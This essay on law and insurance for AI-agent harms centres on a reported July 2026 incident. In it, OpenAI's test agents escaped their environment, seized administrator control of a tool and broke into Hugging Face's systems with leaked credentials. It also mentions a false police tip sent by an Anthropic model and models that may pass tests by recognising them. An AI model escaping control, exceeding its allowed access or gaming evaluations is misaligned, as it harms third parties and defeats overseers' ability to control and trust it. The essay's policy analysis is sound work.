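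Weil replied in August that liability should come first and other policies should fill its gaps. Regulators can require precautions that already exist, but developers who expected to pay for harm would probably take those anyway. Regulators are badly placed to make companies discover new precautions. Weil also said that near-miss damages would address the problem of very large harms, which van der Merwe and colleagues had treated as a reason for regulation.

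Weil accepted that liability leaves some large gaps. Private companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and a court may have no power over a developer abroad. Competition also creates harms that nobody could sue over. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system, Meta would have contributed to the danger, but no court would hold it responsible for OpenAI's haste.

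In a September 2024 Wall Street Journal article, Ramakrishnan argued for relying on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature before the technology developed dangerous abilities. By 2026, Ramakrishnan had concluded that those abilities were emerging and that regulation was urgently needed, mainly because liability gives developers a motive not to look for harm. Legislatures could weaken that motive by imposing extra damages on companies that fail to investigate or to hire independent auditors, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough.

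Both sides want liability and regulation, so they are closer than their titles suggest. Weil has the stronger case where companies can pay damages and precautions have yet to be discovered. Ramakrishnan has the stronger case for a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer, because near-miss damages depend on warnings that may never come and on companies being willing to look for them.

Compulsory testing could help with the second of those problems. The economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modelled it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assuming that nobody knows in advance how much harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders. In their model, neither compulsory testing nor a requirement for official approval was enough to produce the best outcome for society. Combining compulsory testing with liability came close when testing was cheap, even if developers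 could not pay for all the harm.

The earlier example helps explain why. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 risk arises because one system in 100 is dangerous and has a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, while the other 99 are safe. A $10 million test would show which kind the developer has. If the system were dangerous, the developer's expected loss would be 10% of its $10 billion, or $1 billion, so it would abandon a release that would earn only $300 million and save itself $700 million. But only one system in 100 is dangerous, so the developer expects the test to save it just $7 million. It won't pay $10 million for the test, even though the expected saving for society is almost $1 billion.

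If this developer faced both liability and a duty to test, it would test the system and act on what it learned. With liability alone, it would not find out whether the system was dangerous, and with only a duty to test, it could ignore a bad result. The combination would still fail if the developer expected the dangerous system to earn more than $1 billion, or if the system behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

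## Who pays today when an AI agent acts against its maker's wishes?

So far, the victim has paid. Hugging Face repaired its own systems after OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026, and by early October it had taken no legal action. Under American law, it could have tried to sue under the hacking statutes or for negligence, a defective product or an abnormally dangerous activity. Legislators and judges developed these claims for harm done by people or ordinary objects. None of them neatly covers a machine that picks its own target, and each has a different weakness.

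### Hacking laws depend on what somebody knew

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it, though they must usually have lost at least $5,000. Either way, somebody must have entered the computer intentionally. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew at the time which facts made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the staff found out only after the attack was over. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider bringing a charge under the current statute.

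Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. When an employee breaks into a computer for the company's benefit, courts can treat the employee's intent as the company's. But an AI agent is not a person in law, so it has no intent that a prosecutor could attribute to its owner. METR found that some agents' reasoning described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Those words would be damning in an employee's email, but an agent's reasoning doesn't prove what any human knew.

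Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. This is a good argument about carelessness but a weaker one about intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. The Act also bars lawsuits over the negligent design of software, so a victim who proved only that OpenAI had built an insecure test environment would lose.

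### The California lawsuits

California's hacking law is a little wider. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission enters a computer or causes someone or something else to do so. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI under that law in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also cited a section of California's civil code that took effect in January. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

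The new section removes a defense, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence is what happened before the attack. By LASST's account, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and on 26 June they took administrator control of Artifactory, a software tool inside the test environment. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. These facts suggest that OpenAI had reason to expect another escape, but they don't show that it knew its agents would enter Hugging Face's computers.

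LASST must also show that it has a right to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law, under which it brought the claim, lets private parties sue over breaches of other laws only if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. In 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself, so LASST has a reasonable chance on this point.

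LASST's suit seeks a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It also seeks lawyers' fees, but not damages. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, a judge could punish it for contempt of court. But the order would cover only knowing entry, so the next time agents escaped, the two sides would have the same argument about what OpenAI knew.

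OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit". No court had publicly ruled on LASST's claims by mid-November, when two larger cases began. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other non-profits, asks for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. LASST's founder is one of the lawyers. Four days after that complaint was filed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

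California Attorney General Bonta does not have to show that the state lost money. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

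The civil penalties could be small. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. If each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted, it would be $44 million. OpenAI could easily afford either, so it has more to fear from losing profits or from an order to change how it tests models. The penalties would go to public funds and would not cover Hugging Face's repairs.

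### Was OpenAI negligent?

A negligence claim doesn't depend on intent. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

Lack of care is the easiest part of a negligence claim to prove. Stopping the test when the alarm went off on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI somewhat and might have prevented the attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is much stronger here than under the hacking law, because a negligence court asks what a careful company would have expected. By November, those incidents included a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police. A developer would now struggle to persuade a jury that such behaviour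 was unforeseeable.

OpenAI could argue that it had been as careful as everyone else. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Common practice is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the formula for reasonable care, held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

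The weakest part of Hugging Face's case would be the kind of loss it suffered, because courts compensate injuries and damaged property much more readily than purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover the income they had lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of cleaning up. The company could argue that a hijacked server is damaged property, but OpenAI would reply that the machines still worked and that the agents had only simulated their destructive commands.

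The agents also used Hugging Face credentials that had already leaked. OpenAI could ask the jury to blame Hugging Face for part of the harm, and California courts would reduce any award by that share.

### A product that nobody bought

In most American states, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even to a bystander and even if the company was careful. Courts have often hesitated to call software a product, but that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company.

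Product liability is hard to apply to the July incident because it covers companies that put products on the market, and OpenAI never sold or released the research model that did most of the damage. Customers could buy the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version OpenAI was testing, which had some of the usual safeguards turned off. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to extend the law to models that a company is only experimenting with.

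Without that extension, someone harmed by an unfinished model with fewer safeguards has to prove negligence, even though the developer of a finished product with all its safeguards in place may face strict liability.

### Are AI tests like blasting?

American courts already apply strict liability to a few exceptionally dangerous activities. The usual example is blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone follows the rules. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category because no safeguard removes the risk it creates for other people's computers. Under strict liability, a jury would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where researchers disagree.

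Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, admits that the claim is no "slam-dunk". Courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, but the agents took data. Courts might extend the rule to a cyberattack with physical effects, such as one that shut down a hospital. State legislatures could also widen it without waiting for Congress.

Two other parts of the usual test would be hard for a claimant to meet. The activity must be uncommon, and AI agents are now ordinary office software, so a claimant would do better to define the activity narrowly, as testing models' hacking ability with safeguards off. The claimant must also show that a serious danger remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The more convincingly Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had ignored warnings, the more easily OpenAI could reply that reasonable care would have been enough. A claimant can argue both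 negligence and strict liability, but the July incident is much better evidence for negligence.

### What Congress has proposed

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, described his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Ohm's view that existing law might work but would produce years of confusing decisions. Ohm urged strict liability for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably gain nothing from that rule, because nobody was hurt and a website that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

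Hawley is behind two bills that go further. The *AI LEAD Act*, which the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking express promises about a product, and strictly liable for selling or distributing a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, and it treats unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design. Developers could not use a contract to escape liability.

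It also covers developers that are insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. In those cases, the victim could recover damages from the deployer, meaning the person or company that used the AI system. A business would then have a reason to check who made its agent before deploying it.

Hugging Face would still have trouble using the Act. The main tests for a defect apply to the product at the time of sale or distribution, and the research model was never sold or distributed. The bill's definitions allow a company to be a claimant, but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The sponsors mention harm to businesses several times and clearly meant to protect them, so the omission looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

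Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the other bill around the time of the hearing. It would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley said companies would be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

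Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. It is easier to prove than intent but harder than negligence. OpenAI's conduct in July could well qualify, because its staff saw an alarm and let the test continue. Recklessness would be much harder to prove against a company that had no alarms, so this standard would give developers another reason not to look for danger, in addition to those that liability already creates.

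The Hawley–Murphy bill fits the July incident better than the AI LEAD Act because it addresses hacking rather than sales. The AI LEAD Act would do more for people harmed by products they use. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The White House has preferred promises from the industry to legislation. On 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding" but which give victims no grounds to sue.

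### European law protects consumers first

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software, still governs older products.

Under the new directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence it must disclose, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. This matters for AI because few customers could explain why a model with billions of parameters did what it did.

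Makers have several defences. A company is not liable if it shows that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which would protect a developer whose model escaped from an internal test outside the EU. It is also not liable if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. After July 2026, developers can hardly argue this about escaping agents, but they could argue it about a new kind of misbehaviour. Countries may withdraw the second defence in certain cases. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old directive.

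The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It excludes purely financial losses, property used only for work, and breaches of privacy that cause no other harm. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it. A private person whose dataset the agents had copied could not have used it either, because copying data doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

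The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, its residents may stay under the old rules for a while, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped businesses as well as consumers. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business attacked by an agent therefore depends on national law. French courts generally award compensation for financial loss caused by somebody's fault, whereas German courts usually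 require damage to a person, property or another protected right.

The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, names Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. He says neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has replied that the EU's AI Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. Since August 2026, that law has let the Commission demand information from the largest developers and fine them. Fines may well make developers more careful, but they don't compensate those harmed.

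The table applies three of these laws to four invented cases. The entries are judgements about how a court would probably decide.

| Harm | California negligence law | AI LEAD Act, if passed | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company's servers | Doubtful, as the loss is mostly financial | Doubtful, as nobody sold the agent and the company may have no right to sue | No |
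| An agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital, and a patient dies | Yes, if the developer was careless | Doubtful, as nobody sold the agent | No, if the test ran outside the EU |
| An agent that a family bought deletes its photographs | Depends mostly on the contract | Yes, if the agent was defective | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent that a company bought corrupts its sales records | Depends mostly on the contract | Doubtful, as the company may have no right to sue | No |

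### The case against broader liability

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were wary of new rules. Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed that the United States must keep competing with China. Broader liability could slow American companies, because a developer that pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefits may cancel useful releases.

Legal costs also hurt small companies most. If defending a lawsuit costs $3 million, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of that revenue, while a start-up with $6 million in the bank would spend half its money, even if it won. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act reply that small businesses suffer most from unpredictable law and would benefit from a single clear standard. That reply is weakened by the bill's definition of an AI system, which is so broad that it would cover a two-person firm selling a spam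 filter along with OpenAI. Congress could answer much of the objection by limiting the strictest rules to frontier developers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder case because the developer can't take them back. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that holding original developers responsible for what others did with their models would discourage them from sharing their work. The U.S. Senate text addresses this concern by excusing developers when a "substantial modification" was the sole cause of the harm. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer could reasonably have anticipated it, and developers know that some users will remove the safeguards. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial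 activity, which protects a hobbyist but probably not a large company that publishes a model to attract customers.

Supporters of liability can answer that a company has more reason to test a model before release if it cannot recall it afterwards. That is persuasive for dangers a test could reveal, but less so for harm that depends on years of changes by strangers, because the developer would pay for harm it had no real chance to prevent.

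Liability can also penalize companies for being open. LASST took much of its evidence from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from METR's independent study. A company that had published nothing would have been harder to sue. This is a serious objection, since other developers need to learn from such reports. Bonta's complaint suggests a partial answer, because it accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents from investigators. If the law required companies to report every escape, they would gain little legal advantage from keeping quiet.

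### Could the AI system itself be liable?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Utah has gone further and forbidden its courts and agencies to recognise an AI as a legal person.

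Making an AI agent a legal person is not absurd, since companies are legal persons without being human. Supporters can point out that victims could sue an agent with its own insurance fund even when they couldn't tell which human was at fault. But an agent owns only what people give it. A developer could give each agent $10,000 and leave it liable for $10 million of damage, much as some businesses put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. A compulsory fund would prevent this only if it were large enough, and a legislature could require the developer to hold the same fund without making the agent a person.

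Giving AI agents legal personhood would fill one gap in the hacking laws. A court could then find that an agent had acted intentionally and hold its owner responsible, as it can hold an employer responsible for an employee's actions. Legislators can reach the same result more simply by treating an agent's actions as those of the company that runs it.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a different argument for limited rights. They suggest that AI systems able to own property and make enforceable contracts would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. Their proposal aims to prevent conflict with much more capable systems. It would not have helped Hugging Face recover its costs, because the agents involved were pursuing a test score and had no money.

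## Have liability and insurance made other dangerous industries safer?

Companies, like AI agents, can do harm without having the money to pay for it. For decades, small oil companies in Texas drilled wells that they couldn't afford to clean up. A well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater and leak methane until somebody plugs (seals) it. A company with few assets could avoid the expense by going bankrupt, leaving the state with an "orphan" well.

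### Making small oil companies prove they could pay

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas company to post a bond, a guarantee that an outside firm will pay for cleanup if the company does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the company's finances and safety record, so careless companies paid more.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the new requirement, which each company had to meet when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in each year. Companies that closed after the change left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease than those that closed before it. Breaches of water-protection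 rules fell by about a quarter, mostly because small drillers improved or left. The smallest 80% of companies cut their output by about 5%.

We would expect this pattern if bankruptcy had been protecting small companies from the cost of their carelessness. Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well, also fell by 69%, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in neighbouring Louisiana. Blowouts resemble an AI accident more closely than orphan wells do, but the evidence on them is weaker. The records cover whole states, so we can't tell which companies improved, and the margin of error around the 51% runs from about 5% to over 90%.

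A company can also escape a liability by selling the asset that carries it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not changed hands. Wells sold by large companies to small ones were even less likely to have been plugged. Some of these sales make sense, because small companies can run old wells more cheaply, but others leave the clean-up to a buyer who can't pay. An AI developer could similarly shift its liability by licensing a risky model to a company with few assets. A duty to insure would therefore have to apply to whoever runs the model, as well as to the company that trained it.

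### What happens when the price of insurance depends on risk

In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring petrol stations to show that they could pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition. When Michigan's fund ran out of money, the state closed it to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going.

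Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 active sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 active sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 8.81 | 5.78 | −34% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.74 | 4.48 | −22% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 4.20 | 3.26 | −22% |

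By one estimate, the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. One large insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for an old single-walled one. At those prices, the owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early. Doing the work a year sooner cost about $2,700, so it paid to replace the tanks before they leaked.

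Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners there might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, though they risked fines of $11,000 a day and would have struggled to sell a contaminated site. Neither explanation seems to account for the whole difference.

Owners in all three states had cover, so the study is evidence for pricing insurance by risk, not for simply making it compulsory. If every AI developer had to buy the same policy at the same price, the policy would compensate victims but give developers no more reason to be careful than the Illinois fund gave petrol stations.

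### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Bonds and tank insurance mostly protect outsiders. Scholars disagree more about whether liability protects a company's own customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for widely sold products it often costs more than it is worth, because companies that injure customers lose sales anyway and regulators already set safety standards for cars, drugs and aircraft. Between 1976 and 1986, the cost of claims against makers of small aircraft rose from $24 million to $210 million, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that liability had essentially no effect. Legal expenses take more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

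Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies tested the move from negligence to a stricter rule, so the studies can't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Aircraft are also unusual because a maker must prevent crashes to have a working product. Lawsuits can reveal facts that regulators and customers then act on. Goldberg and Zipursky add that people wronged by a company should be able to hold it to account, whether or not this deters anyone.

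They are right about what the studies tested, but this leaves the size of liability's benefit unknown. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, who can't punish it by buying from someone else. This is the most useful point for AI, because an organisation attacked by an escaped agent is in that position.

Liability can also make a product's users less careful. In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that cut-off to test this effect in a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. A plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18, so a sudden change in its accident rate at that age probably comes from the people who fly and maintain it. Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and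 Moral Hazard* (2013) that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% once owners could no longer sue the maker. Owners retired older planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans.

The designs were already fixed, so the study can't show whether liability leads makers to build safer planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that higher liability costs made flying more dangerous by reducing sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35%. Recession and expensive fuel also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not account for the whole drop.

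Like a pilot, and unlike a bystander, a business that uses an AI agent can help prevent accidents. It decides which accounts the agent can reach and whether anyone checks its work. If the developer had to pay for every mistake the agent made, the business would have less reason to limit the agent's access or check its work.

### When liability drives suppliers away

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of a jaw implant that had failed in many patients, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied one of the materials. Other suppliers saw that selling to a small market could expose them to enormous claims, and many stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

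Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect of liability risk on implant innovation by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. In a 2019 draft, they report that implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, even excluding jaw and breast implants. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, were less affected. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

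They say this could happen again in AI, because many AI start-ups depend on a few large suppliers. If victims of bankrupt medical start-ups could sue the company that supplied the model, that company might stop serving the medical field.

Lawsuits against the companies that design a product have done less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Makers introduced about 40% fewer new products in a category while they fought major lawsuits over it, which typically took seven years. Their rate of new products then recovered, and the later products had fewer and less severe reported problems. This suggests that liability works best when it falls on whoever can make the product safer. For an AI agent, that will usually be the developer or the business using it, and seldom the company that rents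 out the computers.

### Nuclear power and the Price–Anderson Act

When commercial nuclear power began, insurers had no accident record to base prices on. In 1957 they would insure a reactor for up to $60 million, far less than a serious accident could cost. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

Reactor owners have since replaced the government as the main source of money for accident claims. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. With a possible 5% surcharge, the insurance and contributions could total more than $16 billion. Congress decides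 whether to pay any costs beyond that.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million could take more than six years. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer of coverage. Claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million in today's money. But Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American pool.

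The cap is a subsidy, because it leaves the public to bear part of the risk. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm above a $16 billion cap is:

0.000001 × $484 billion = $484,000 a year

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity. If accidents were 100 times as likely as in the example, the subsidy would be 100 times as large. Much of it would exist even without the Act, because no electricity company could pay $500 billion. The cap just limits what a company pays sooner than bankruptcy would, and in return victims have a fund to claim from.

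The pool may also have improved safety by making owners pay for one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the results when setting premiums. Government inspectors tightened their own rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the pool contributed.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest parallel to AI agents, since they act on their own among people who never agreed to the risk. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

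California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later paid about $2 million in fines for failing to report the crash properly. Losing the permits hurt far more because it immediately stopped the company's driverless service in the state. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The case shows that suspending a permit can work much faster than a lawsuit. It also shows that officials depend on the company for information, since they learned about the dragging only from another government agency.

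A lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot took much longer. Autopilot steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it. In 2019, a driver in Florida using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a junction. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a driver's duty to supervise does not always protect the maker from liability. But it came more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had sold millions more cars.

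Britain has tried to settle these questions before many such cars are on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver before the government can authorise it as self-driving. A named company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. This would spare victims most of the difficulties that Hugging Face faces, because they wouldn't have to work out whose software failed. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no safety record yet.

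The best safety data come from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with claims against human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have produced about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims, while Waymo's cars produced nine and two. Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims are a small number, but the difference is too large to be luck.

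California's permit rules let the state remove Cruise's cars while Waymo's kept running, but the data don't show that permits made the cars safer. Cruise held permits from the same state agencies as Waymo and had a worse safety record.

### What insurers will cover for AI

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer policies through the start-up Armilla. These policies mostly cover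 costly errors in a system's ordinary work, rather than attacks on strangers by a model that has escaped.

Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million because an AI agent fails. The expected total is $100 million. If the failures are independent, like house fires in different towns, the actual total will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can plan for it. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

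Governments could make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes, and require more cover for more capable models. A model that answers customers' questions might need a few million dollars of cover, and one that can break into computers might need billions. The requirement would spare most small companies. A developer would need less cover if its model did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so somebody independent would have to run the tests.

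For a catastrophe, the sums become very large. Take again the developer whose system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and which could halve that risk for $50 million. With $100 billion of compulsory cover, an insurer that knew the odds would reduce the premium by:

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

That discount would be just enough to pay for the precaution. But the insurer would need $100 billion to pay a claim. If investors wanted an extra 3% a year to put that money at risk, the developer would have to pay $3 billion, ten times what the release would earn, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Even the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, was only about $700 billion in 2024.

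A pool like the one for reactors would be cheaper, because developers would pay only after an accident. But six developers that each promised $10 billion could cover only 6% of a $1 trillion loss. The pool's main value might be to give each developer a financial reason to ask how carefully the others were testing.

### Pricing a harm that has never happened

An insurer that has seen thousands of tanks leak can tell which others are likely to, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. To be 95% confident that each developer's yearly chance of causing one is no higher than 1 in 1,000, we would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. Six developers would take 500 years to accumulate that much experience, and they replace their models every few months.

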